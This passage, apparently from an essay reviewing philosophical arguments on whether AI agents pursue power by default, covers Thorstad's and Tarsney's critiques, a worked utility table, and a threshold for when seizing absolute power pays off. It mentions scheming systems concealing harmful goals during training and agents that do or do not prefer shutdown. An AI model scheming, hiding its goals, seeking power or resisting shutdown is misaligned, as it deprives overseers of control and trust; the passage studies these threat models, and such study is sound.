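The model's answer is weak evidence about what a system would do, because the question was about an imaginary situation and the model had no opportunity to act. Thorstad points out that a system with harmful goals would have little reason to reveal them. A system can also understand what people want without wanting it, and a scheming system in Carlsmith's sense would need that understanding to perform well in training.

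Thorstad's stronger, more general conclusion is that arguments about power-seeking need assumptions about how agents learn and what environments they learn in. A simplicity prior is one such assumption, and the evidence from neural networks supports it much better for input-output functions than for goals.

### Choices that no measure of power can predict

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends instrumental convergence against Thorstad and Gallow. It describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can choose there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or computing power might allow, any agent that cares about outcomes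 at all will choose it.

Real choices usually involve a trade-off, so neither position includes the other. Tarsney tries to widen the comparison by relabelling outcomes, as in the orbit theorem, but proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the others equally probable. The second lets it make one outcome three times as probable as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

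| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If we know only that no outcome is special in advance, we can't say which kind of agent is more likely, so we can't predict the choice.

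A simplicity prior could fill this gap. Suppose that we number the ten outcomes from 0 to 9 and use the six-token language. The hard-to-please goal `= 1 s` has three tokens and the easy-to-please goal `− = 1 s` has four, so the first goal has six times the weight. The even shorter program `s` also favours the second ability, which has an expected reward of 5.25, compared with 5 for the first ability. The prior therefore lets us make a prediction that we could not make from ignorance, but it applies to a trained system only if training favours the same short goals as the language.

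According to Tarsney, the clearest exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position than this, because it can choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, but no agent can gain it while many systems and people limit each other, as they do today.

Even for an agent with a realistic chance of such power, pursuing it may involve risks. Suppose that an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and that it expects u if it does not seek power. An attempt to gain absolute power fails with probability p and then leads to the worst outcome. The attempt is worthwhile only if

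1 − p > u

An agent that expects 0.2 without seeking power would accept any risk of failure below 80%, while one that expects 0.99 would accept only a risk below 1%.

Tarsney also notes that power does not always come at others' expense. If friends want the same pizza toppings, and each would go along with anything another suggested, then each has absolute power over the order. Conflict is more likely when agents want different things and won't give way. He remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about, though he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

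An agent that prefers shutdown to every other outcome, and can shut down at any time, already expects a utility of 1 and gains nothing from absolute power. If utilities are random and shutdown is one of ten possible outcomes, only about one agent in ten prefers shutdown. Under a prior based on program length, or after training that rewards accepting shutdown, the share could be far higher or lower.
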